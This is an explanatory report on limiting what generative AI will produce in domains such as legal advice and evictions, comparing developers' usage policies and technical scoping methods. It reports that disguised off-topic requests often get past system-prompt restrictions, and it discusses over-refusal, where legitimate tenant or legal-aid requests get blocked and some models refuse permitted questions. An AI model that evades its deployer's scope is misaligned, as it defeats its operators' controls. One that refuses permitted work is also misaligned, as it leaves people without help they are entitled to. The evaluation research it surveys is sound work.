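# Restricting generative AI by domain: elections, medicine, law and official documents

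## What does it mean to restrict a generative model by domain?

A domain restriction limits what a generative AI model may produce in one area of use, such as answers about how to vote, medical advice or court papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues defines generative AI as AI that creates new text, images or audio by learning patterns from existing data. The models behind today's chatbots are also general-purpose, so one model can explain a statute, write a poem and fix a spreadsheet. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model is not built for a single subject, so keeping it from giving legal advice requires a rule.

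The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer builds a product on it, and may be a different company. For example, a shop can run a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI or Google. The user is the person who types the request. The model is also distinct from the product. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A restriction can therefore be built into the model or into other parts of the product.

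### Subject, function and destination

In this report, a domain is an area of use. A rule-writer can define one by subject (medicine, housing law), by function (advising a patient, advising a tenant) or by destination (a court filing). These definitions can cover different uses, as an eviction shows.

A tenant in New York who is two months behind on the rent and has just received court papers might ask a chatbot what a landlord must prove before a court will order an eviction. The tenant might then give the dates and the amount owed, mention a broken boiler, and ask whether to pay, settle or fight. Next, the tenant might ask the chatbot to draft the answer, the document responding to the landlord's claims. A landlord tired of waiting for the judge might ask for an eviction notice in the name of the court or of a city marshal, the officer who carries out evictions in New York City.

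The vocabulary hardly changes across the four: landlord, tenant, rent, premises, notice, docket number, a date. Almost everything else does.

| Request | Function | Where the text goes | What can go wrong | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain eviction law | General information | No further than the reader | A wrong or outdated rule | Answer it |
| Advise this tenant | Tailored advice | The tenant's own decision | A bad strategy, a lost home | Involve a competent person, or refer the tenant to one |
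| Draft the tenant's answer | Preparing a legal document | The court's file | A missing defence, an invented citation | Draft it for review before filing |
| Forge an eviction notice | Deception | The tenant's door, or the police | An unlawful eviction | Refuse |

A rule by subject ("no housing law") stops all four requests, including the harmless first one. A rule by function ("no tailored advice") stops the advice and probably the draft, but not the forged notice, which contains no advice. A rule about court filings stops the draft of the tenant's answer but also misses the forgery, because the notice is made to look as if it came from a court and isn't filed with one. Stopping the forgery requires a rule that specifically covers documents falsely presented as coming from an official source.

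American law already separates legal information from legal advice by function. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the doctrine of unauthorized practice of law, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to one person's situation. Details vary by state, but the test usually depends on the act, regardless of whether a person, a book or a chatbot performs it. The National Center for State Courts' *What's the difference between legal advice and legal information?* describes information as covering the rules of the court and a person's options, and advice as strategy. An adviser writing for the University of Sussex describes a renter whose chatbot had found all the relevant law but could not tell her what that law could do for her.

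### Why restrict by domain at all

The most obvious reason to restrict a generative model by domain is that mistakes in some domains can have serious consequences. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025), a paper on software for New York rental law, cites estimates that American landlords bring over 1.1 million eviction cases a year, that as many as 90% of the tenants have no lawyer, and that up to 75% lose. Some legal losses are also permanent. For example, a person who misses a deadline in deportation proceedings may have nothing left to appeal.

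A model can also spread a mistake more widely than a lawyer can. A lawyer who misunderstands the rules misleads their own clients, while a model can give the same bad answer to everyone who asks a similar question. Different models can also share a fault. Escher and colleagues had four practising lawyers read ten chatbot conversations each. In the foreclosure set, when asked how to stop the forced sale of a home, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all suggested ways to do so, such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing lawyer thought it was critical to learn about the homeowner's finances first, since delay might gain the homeowner nothing. Ten conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that switching chatbots would not have helped.

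A third concern is that nobody is accountable for a chatbot's advice. A client can sue a careless lawyer for malpractice, and professional rules require the lawyer to keep the client's information confidential, but neither protection applies to a chatbot. In one conversation from the same audit, a chatbot asked an immigrant about their arrest history and whether their visa had expired. The immigration lawyer who read it objected that no confidentiality rule covered the immigrant's reply.

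Official documents raise a different worry, because people obey a notice on the authority of the name at its head. The Brooklyn District Attorney's 2018 *Brooklyn Man Indicted for Allegedly Forging Marshal’s Notice To Illegally Evict Tenants* describes an example. According to the indictment, the man called the police on a Saturday, said that two tenants had returned after an eviction, and produced two marshal's notices. The marshal's office was closed and the notices appeared valid, so the police ordered the tenants out. On Monday the tenants called the office, which had no record of any eviction, and the docket number belonged to a different building. In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Nevada (2026) warned the public about a "Final Court-Ordered Mandatory Collection Notice" that no Nevada court had issued. Some copies carried a code or link for payment. The Brooklyn case predates chatbots,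 so the argument for restricting models here has to rest on how much easier they make it to produce such documents, or how much more convincing they make them.

Most of these reasons, though not borrowed authority, are also reasons for licensing professions, so the standard complaint about licensing applies to them too. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), accepts that the lawyers' monopoly exists to protect quality, but says that it limits access and can become a way of propping up lawyers' earnings. Escher and colleagues, who want the rules against unlicensed practice enforced against chatbots, report findings consistent with his criticism. They found that lawyers file more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers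 in a year.

### Bars, gates and single-domain products

Restrictions differ in strength. A bar is a rule or mechanism that stops the model from giving anyone output in the domain. A gate allows the output on a condition, such as review by a professional or proof of the user's identity. In the eviction example, the forged notice is a natural candidate for a bar, the advice and the draft for a gate, and the explanation of the law for neither. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats these cases in much the same way, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also set a condition for tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence.

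If the condition is a lawyer's review and the tenant has no lawyer, the gate works as a bar. By the estimates above, most tenants facing eviction are in that position. Josh Marcus of *The Independent* reports that Lynn White, who had fallen behind on payments for a mobile home in Long Beach, California, could not afford a lawyer and lost the first round with a court-appointed one. White then represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to look for flaws in the judge's decisions, research case law and draft responses, and got the eviction overturned. This is a single case, and newspapers have more reason to report a win than a loss. Still, a strict gate on tailored legal advice would have kept that help from White as well as from the people the chatbot would have misled.

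A developer or deployer also has to choose a default. They can give a general model a list of forbidden domains and allow everything else, or they can scope the product, which means confining it to one permitted domain and having it refuse everything else. A paper on AI published by the New York Courts proposes scoped chatbots that people without lawyers could use to look up their rights and duties in landlord-tenant disputes and evictions. If the deployer forgets to list a domain, the first approach allows it and the second refuses it. Scoping by subject also doesn't separate the four eviction requests, since all of them, including the forgery, fall within the permitted subject.

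### Where a restriction can act

A restriction can act at five places: the contract with the user, the model's training, a classifier, verified access, and the institutional channel.

The contract is the usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make these policies legally binding by writing them into terms of service or model licences, and that the policies authorise penalties such as a cap on queries or a ban. A policy binds people but does not change what the model can do. The landlord who requests a forged notice breaches the policy, but the breach has consequences only if the developer notices it.

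Training changes how the model itself responds. Developers reward the answers they want and penalise the others, until the model declines certain requests or keeps to generalities. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a statement of principles for its Claude models, favoured the response that least gave the impression of specific legal advice. The 2026 version dropped that line. Escher and colleagues tested models on questions built from 65 court cases about unlicensed practice, and found that Claude Fable 5, which came out after the change, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The new principles may not account for the whole gap, because the two models probably also differ in size and design.

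A classifier is a separate model that scores a request or an answer and triggers a block, a warning or a hand-over to another model. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which supplies data and categories for building such classifiers, draws the line close to where the lawyers do. It allows general information, including how to file paperwork, but not guidance specific to one person's circumstances.

A verified-access programme gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions in a domain. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar programme for eviction cases would most obviously admit legal-aid lawyers, and someone would have to check their licences.

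The institutional channel is the court, clinic, election authority or agency that a text must pass through to have effect. In a Queens case over $44,793.48 in unpaid rent, the landlords' lawyer cited fake and probably AI-generated precedents, and Judge Kimon Thermos fined him or her, as *Hell Gate* reported in *Queens Judge Fines Landlord's Attorney For Using 'Incoherent' AI Slop*. This kind of check works whether a person or any model wrote the text, but only if the text reaches the institution. The tenant's answer has to go through the court, but a forger will avoid the marshal's office if possible, and in Brooklyn the office was closed for the weekend.

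The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that the failure of any one matters less.

### What the request leaves out

The first objection to restricting a model by domain is that the model rarely has any information about how its text will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline that links to a malicious web page, which the model never receives. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails at all. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) describes the same problem in safety training, which tends to map a prompt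 straight to a response even though the same prompt can mean different things in different circumstances.

In the eviction example, the objection is strong against a restriction on forged notices but much weaker against one on tailored advice. A legal-aid group might want a sample to show tenants what a fake looks like, and a careful forger can request a blank template and add the marshal's name afterwards. A tenant seeking advice, by contrast, supplies the circumstances that make it tailored. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on flawed legal and medical advice from their argument and agree that studying models makes sense there. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, argues that some measures belong in the model and others downstream.

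Missing context produces two kinds of error. A miss is a prohibited request or answer that the restriction lets through, such as the forger's innocent-looking template. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the restriction blocks, such as the legal-aid group's specimen. Making the same classifier stricter generally reduces misses but increases false refusals.

Counting either error requires agreement on what falls within the restricted domain, and even people who have thought hard about this do not fully agree. In a study by Escher and colleagues, two team members wrote the test questions and scoring rules, then separately labelled 102 chatbot answers as legal advice or not. Their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The language model that then labelled all 26,910 answers scored 0.62 and 0.59 against them. The study's main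 result, that 58.4% of the answers contained legal advice, is therefore approximate.

The trade-off between missed forgeries and false refusals is worse when forgery requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 10,000 eviction requests seek a forgery, and that a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests. It misses one forgery request and blocks about 100 legitimate ones, so roughly eleven of every twelve blocked requests are legitimate. Lowering the threshold to catch the tenth forgery request would probably block even more legitimate ones.

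## What do developers' usage policies forbid, and who enforces them?

For most commercial models, the developer decides what counts as a violation and publishes the rules in its usage policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced new versions of their policies in November 2026, and their rules on professional advice are now similar. Anyone may ask a general question, but a business that advises people on their own cases has to involve a qualified person. This requirement is hard to enforce because the developer usually can't tell whether the business has complied.

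### From approving applications to monitoring them

At first, deployers submitted their applications to OpenAI for approval before launch. The changelog in its usage policies goes back to February 2021, when the company made clear that it would not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. The next month it added detailed requirements for individual use cases, and by November it had one list of uses it almost always approved and another of uses it disallowed.

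This system ended in the autumn of 2022. In October OpenAI let deployers launch without waiting for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications. It would instead use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and it is hard to imagine a review team keeping up with the growth that followed. Still, application review suited a rule about professional advice better than monitoring does, because a reviewer could ask a start-up for the name of its lawyer, while monitoring covers only prompts and answers, which look the same whether or not a lawyer reads the answer before the client does.

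OpenAI merged sets of rules in two of the five later revisions. In February 2023 it combined its rules on use cases with its rules on content, and in October 2025 it adopted a single set for all its products. The current text took effect on 20 November 2026.

One clause in OpenAI's usage policies forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI does not define "appropriately". The clause also forbids stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

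The other clause forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance, law, medicine and migration. OpenAI counts decisions, transactions and submissions as actions, so the clause would presumably cover an AI agent that files court papers on its own. The human reviewer does not need a licence.

### The ban that OpenAI did not announce

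News sites misreported the October 2025 revision as a new ban on medical and legal advice. IBTimes UK, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice*. Roth, in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*, traces the claim to a since-deleted post by the betting platform Kalshi, which announced that "ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice". Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the terms were not new. Kanchwala (2025), in *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*, also quotes him as saying that the model's behaviour "remains unchanged".

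Singhal was right about the model. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers had celebrated the supposed ban too early, and that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. People had confused two kinds of rule. Klyman distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which governs what users do, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does. A developer can change either without changing the other.

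Singhal was nearly right about the terms. The earlier ChatGPT policy, which Roth quotes, forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional" and without disclosure that AI had helped. The October 2025 wording forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's appropriate involvement. Roth concludes that the rules had not changed, but the new clause dropped the duty to disclose AI's help, and "appropriate involvement" is probably looser than "review".

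Both versions left it unclear whether a tenant who asked ChatGPT about their own eviction was breaking the terms. The 2026 wording mostly settles this, because a tenant asking on their own behalf is not building or offering a tool for others. This looks like the most important change to the advice rule in years, yet OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not single it out. The closest item is a line about clarified requirements for high-stakes uses.

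### Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas

Anthropic's rule on professional advice has changed less than the list of areas it covers. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review it first and to disclose the use of AI. The policy also barred businesses from automating decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing. In June 2024 Anthropic moved those decisions onto a list of high-risk uses, which it allowed with human review and disclosure. The practical difference may have been small, since a decision that a person properly reviews was arguably never automated.

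Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers, not dealings between businesses. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that this version replaced seven broad categories with eleven named areas and dropped automated news content from the list.

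The first three areas (legal, medical and finance) mostly concern advice. The legal area covers telling a person what to do in a specific legal matter and preparing documents for them to sign or file. The other eight mostly concern decisions about people: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The housing area includes ranking rental applicants, ending a tenancy and starting an eviction.

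In all eleven, Anthropic imposes two duties:

- A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. That person stays responsible for the result.
- The person who receives the advice, or whom the decision affects, must be clearly told that AI was used. The notice need not name Claude or Anthropic.

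The requirements do not cover general information unless someone applies it to an individual's circumstances, which is close to the line that American law draws between legal information and legal advice. They also exclude help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given, and internal drafting or research that isn't itself the final recommendation. Nor do they apply when the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without using judgement about the individual.

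Anthropic also waives human review, where the law permits, for four kinds of decision that wholly favour the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount doesn't qualify. The waiver probably exists because a wrong refusal hurts someone who may be unable to contest it, while a wrong approval costs an insurer or agency some money. It doesn't cover housing, so a letting agent who uses Claude to approve a rental application still needs a qualified reviewer, even though approval favours the applicant. This may be because approving one applicant means turning away the others.

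### The eviction requests under both policies

The two policies give similar answers on the four requests from the eviction example, at least when a business offers the tool.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Explain eviction law | Allowed | Allowed as general information |
| Advise this tenant | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved | A qualified person must review the advice first, and the tenant must know about the AI |
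| Draft the tenant's answer | As for advice, if the draft is tailored; no automatic filing without human review | As for advice; the legal area names documents to sign or file |
| Forge an eviction notice | Forbidden as deceit, fraud or impersonation | Forbidden as a falsified government document |

The policies are harder to apply to a tenant who types the facts into the chatbot directly. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover this tenant, but Anthropic's is less clear. Its requirements apply to users who "provide" a recommendation, which suggests advising someone else, but its definition of a user includes individuals on its own app. Read very literally, the policy could require the tenant to hire a lawyer to review the chatbot's answer. Anthropic surely doesn't intend this, and a sentence exempting people who ask about their own affairs would remove the doubt.

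These rules bind the developer's customers but not the developer itself. A start-up that builds a tenant-advice chatbot on an OpenAI model must involve a licensed professional, but tenants can put the same questions to OpenAI's own ChatGPT without one. This distinction is hard to defend if the worry is bad advice, although people may well trust a product sold as a housing adviser more than they trust a general chatbot.

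The policies also cover landlords. A property company that asks Claude which tenants to evict must have a qualified person review the output and must tell the tenants that it used AI. On a plain reading, though, the exclusion for fixed rules would exempt software that starts an eviction case against every tenant who is 60 days behind on rent, because the model makes no judgement. Those tenants might be worse off under the fixed rule than under the model's judgement, because the rule can't take account of circumstances such as a broken boiler.

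### What other developers forbid

The best count of what the rest of the industry forbids dates from 2024. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood that April. Of these developers, 18 kept their main model's weights closed and 12 released them. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses they prohibited, and then went back through all 30 to mark which prohibitions each one contained.

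Most policies named misinformation and harassment (26 each). Far fewer restricted political content (nine) or medical advice (eight), and only Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI restricted legal and financial advice. Klyman describes all nine developers that restricted political content as start-ups. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such restrictions. The number of prohibited uses ranged from six at the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates to 69 at Anthropic.

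These numbers measure how explicit a policy is more than how much it forbids. Klyman marked a category only where the wording nearly matched, but all 30 policies banned illegal content in general terms, so a policy that never mentions documents may still forbid forging a court notice. Open-weight developers listed more prohibited uses on average than closed developers (24.5 against 20), even though they have few ways to detect violations once people run the model on their own machines. Klyman suggests that adding a prohibition has little downside for a developer that can't enforce it.

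The count is also out of date. Anthropic was one of the nine with restrictions on political content, and its June 2024 policy forbade promoting any candidate, party or position. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the rule to deception, disruption and voter targeting, after users complained that it hindered policy research and civic education. Rijo reports that the November 2026 version also removed the general ban on personalised targeting of voters. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning and lobbying. A volunteer could therefore now use Claude to write an honest leaflet for a council candidate, but using ChatGPT for this appears to break OpenAI's rules.

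Such differences complicate enforcement for cloud companies that rent out many developers' models. Klyman notes that Amazon Web Services carried models from several developers with substantially different policies, and found little evidence that such companies had built the tools to enforce each one. Customers must still comply with the developer's policy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, warns that those who use Claude through Amazon or Google are just as bound by Anthropic's policy as those who buy it from Anthropic.

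### Monitoring, penalties and appeals

The company that writes a usage policy is also the first to enforce it. At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and the company may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Until November 2026, it reserved the right to act when it learned of a violation, but Rijo noticed that it may now act when it suspects one. The lower threshold makes sense for a rule about professional review, since monitoring can rarely prove that no lawyer was involved. It also means that a legitimate legal-aid service could lose access over a suspicion.

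Anthropic offset this a little by restoring warnings as a penalty, which its 2023 policy had included but its 2024 policy had not. It also states that triggering an automatic block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules.

OpenAI likewise monitors use, and may withdraw access or impose other penalties. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake. OpenAI can also exempt partners from some restrictions, case by case and with conditions. Anthropic reserves the right to make similar exceptions for certain government customers. A hospital or court service with enough bargaining power might therefore negotiate changes to the standard terms that a small clinic has to accept.

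Little is known about how often developers enforce their policies. Klyman cites a transparency study of 14 developers, in which ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Social media companies regularly publish enforcement reports, although Klyman adds that even those leave out a great deal.

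Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a rare figure for violations. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002% broke its election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it comes to around five conversations, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The figure also depends on what the rules forbid, since every request for a campaign speech would have counted as a violation under the 2024 policy. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic acts on violations.

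The misuse Anthropic describes publicly is mostly large-scale deception. Its October 2026 announcement mentions state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Such operations leave patterns across many accounts and messages that monitoring can detect. A landlord who wants one forged notice leaves much less evidence, and a start-up that has quietly stopped paying its reviewing lawyer leaves nothing unusual in its prompts.

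### Who carries the liability

Usage policies are thinly enforced, but Klyman argues that they still move responsibility, and with it legal liability, from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licences even required users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of the model. Klyman objects that policies often give users duties they cannot carry out. It may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for using a model to spread self-harm content, but it is much less reasonable when the user is a vulnerable person who turned to the chatbot for help.

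Lawyers read OpenAI's advice clause the same way. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the 2025 revision as an attempt to limit liability without changing how the tools worked. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, told Bloomberg Government that nobody knows whether the terms will be enough for the shift to hold up in court. He also thought OpenAI might countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, for breaking the terms. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice, which the terms disclaim. Roberts expected the burden to fall on people without lawyers, who would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

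The 2026 wording weakens part of this argument. If a tenant no longer breaks the advice clause by asking for advice, OpenAI can hardly use that clause to blame the tenant for relying on the answer. The responsibility now falls mainly on businesses that build or offer advice tools, which can hire a lawyer far more easily than a tenant two months behind on the rent.

Businesses are also the group most likely to obey. Klyman grants that policies may restrain corporate users, because companies worry about legal risk, but doubts that they do much to change the average individual's behaviour. Klyman thinks private companies will probably comply with the licences of open-weight models too, even though the developer could never police them. Klyman has no compliance data to test this prediction, but the mechanism is believable. Cornelißen warns product teams that once a rule is explicit in the policy,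 a customer or their own legal department can hold them to it. On that account, much of the enforcement happens inside the deployer's own company, before the developer notices a violation.

But a cautious legal department can instead choose a model with fewer rules. Klyman suggests that some developers publish no use restrictions for this reason. The customers of a developer with a strict policy may therefore be careful partly because less careful customers chose other models.

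### What the EU AI Act adds

Governments have mostly left developers to enforce their own policies. China is an exception. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, as Klyman describes them, require providers to act against illegal use with warnings, limits on functions, or suspension. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman notes that the Act doesn't require developers to enforce those policies.

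The Act does have its own use categories, however. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses. For some other systems, including chatbots, it mainly requires openness about the AI, and it leaves most remaining uses alone. General-purpose models have separate rules. The high-risk list in Annex III includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, migration, policing, elections and the courts, so it is much closer to the part of Anthropic's list about decisions than to the part about advice. For example, the entry on courts covers tools that help judges research and apply the law, but no entry covers a chatbot that advises a tenant.

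The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest.

A developer's terms can matter even if nobody monitors compliance, because the Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intends for it. If a recruitment agency uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, and the supplier never intended it for hiring, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and provision for human oversight. The original supplier would normally have to cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

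That gives suppliers a reason to write broad exclusions into their terms, whether or not they intend to enforce them. Such an exclusion might leave the agency with all the duties of a provider and less of the information it needs to meet them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have written one into its general policy. Both allow a model to help with hiring if a person reviews the result, and this conditional permission probably would not count as a clear exclusion.

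## Can a model be confined to a single domain?

A usage policy doesn't change what a model can do, so a letting agency's repairs chatbot will still write a love poem if a tenant asks for one. A deployer who wants a product to handle only one subject has to scope it, and several methods now exist for this. Most of them stop ordinary off-topic questions much better than they stop deliberate attempts to get round them. One method has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers less than a deployer would want.

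### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest method is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the deployer writes and the model receives before the user's first message. A deployer might tell the model to answer only questions about repairs. This method is weak because the instructions and the user's message reach the model as one stream of text, and both influence the answer. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who want AI products to "stay in their lane", point out that any fragment of the input can override an earlier instruction. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, which makes them more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

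In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model is to stay within an assigned domain. They used system prompts to turn each model into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. They asked each assistant 50 on-topic questions in English and 3,351 off-topic ones taken from an exam-style benchmark. The off-topic questions came in two forms, one plain and one reworded to look like part of the assistant's job.

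| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

A system prompt did poorly at blocking disguised questions on the open-weight models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). Mistral did best of the three, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. The system prompt worked well on Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may do better.

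Exam questions are a fairly easy test, however, because a bank's assistant is more likely to face a question about tax, which is close to its subject, than one about college physics. Lei and colleagues also got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer off-topic requests by using another disguise, which they don't disclose. A model that has answered one disguised question is also more likely to answer the next. As a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 68.9% of disguised questions in fresh conversations, but only 2.8% once it had answered one.

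Rewording the instructions may not help much. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests AI agents on security tasks with a written limit on what they may do. Some agents received the limit as a casual message and others as a formal brief with a list of rules. Across eight models, the violation rate differed by only 0.4 percentage points between the two versions, while the gap between the best and worst models was over 50 points. If chatbots behave the same way, a deployer will gain more from changing the model than from rewording the prompt.

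Repeating the instruction can help a great deal, though. When Lei and colleagues followed each user message with a reminder to go back to the system prompt, Llama 3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still answered 98.3% of on-topic questions. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller commercial model, far too strict, cutting the share of on-topic questions it answered from 96.7% to 56.6%. A deployer would have to test the reminder on its own model before relying on it.

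### Training the model to refuse everything else

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, made an early comparison of the alternatives. They gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small even then, a narrow job such as judging whether a film review was positive, and tried to make them refuse everything else. Besides system prompts, they tested four methods:

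- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, with "I cannot answer that" as the correct response to every irrelevant request.
- Preference training gives the model a better and a worse response to each request, and rewards it for favouring the better one.
- A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input and decides whether to refuse.
- Circuit breakers retrain the model so that an irrelevant request derails its internal processing.

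Circuit breakers make a model produce gibberish rather than a polite refusal. When the researchers asked for a letter to the writer's younger self, the model repeated "words words TV" and then just "TV". A deployer would presumably want to catch this output and replace it with a more presentable message.

System prompts alone did badly. Fine-tuning worked best when the training examples included many kinds of irrelevant request, and circuit breakers did better when the examples covered only a few kinds. Most of the methods needed little data, sometimes as few as 128 examples. Yunis and colleagues recommended starting with fine-tuning or a probe, partly because circuit breakers were hard to tune.

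Their own results give a reason to prefer the probe. In one experiment they allowed the model to do maths and program execution, and trained it to refuse six other kinds of task. The fine-tuned model refused 99% of requests for those six kinds, but only 52% of requests for kinds left out of the training. The probe refused 93% of the unfamiliar requests and wrongly refused 4% of the permitted ones. The researchers then swapped the two groups, so that the training covered only two kinds of irrelevant request. This time the fine-tuned model refused 28% of unfamiliar requests, compared with 42% for a system prompt alone. The probe refused 91%, but it also wrongly refused 19% of permitted requests.

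Refusing unfamiliar requests probably matters most in practice, since the public will always ask for things that nobody thought to include in the training data. Yunis and colleagues also attacked their scoped models with adversarial prompts and concluded that none of the methods was close to perfect.

### Using the model's internal activity

Later research gives more support to probes. In a small test on two Llama 3.2 models, Delcourt and colleagues found that these simple classifiers could separate science and technology questions from others with over 90% accuracy. System prompts were fragile and often made the models worse at their permitted task.

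*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method for detecting off-topic requests without training on examples of them, which an ordinary probe needs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the method uses a sparse autoencoder to translate the activity in each layer into a short list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The method learns from on-topic text alone which features in one layer usually follow which features in the layer before. It then flags any request that produces unusual sequences.

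This worked well when the off-topic text was very different, and fairly well when the topics were broad. It did much worse on 150 narrowly defined requests, such as particular banking queries. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to tell such requests apart. A chatbot for tenants would probably have the same problem, because a landlord's question about ending a tenancy involves nearly all the same concepts as a tenant's.

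Developers can also push a model towards refusing by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies this to models that handle images as well as text, and reports a better balance between correct and false refusals than the methods it was compared with. Lei and colleagues got improvements of about 3 to 17 points from a similar technique, but had to search for the right settings for each model and task.

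A more drastic option is to train a model only on the permitted domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes this for fields such as beam analysis in structural engineering, but acknowledges that the boundary between beam analysis and general structural mechanics is unclear. Such a model also lacks the broad language skills that make large models useful. In a toy test of sorting and reordering characters, Emde and colleagues, whose own method is described below, found that a small single-domain model produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger general model.

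### GOV.UK Chat and checks on the answer

The methods above mostly try to stop an off-topic request before the model answers it. A deployer can also check the model's answer before the user receives it. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its services and guidance, chose to do this in July 2024. Their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains that testers trying to make the chatbot misbehave had exposed several problems that the team didn't believe they could fix by rewriting the prompt.

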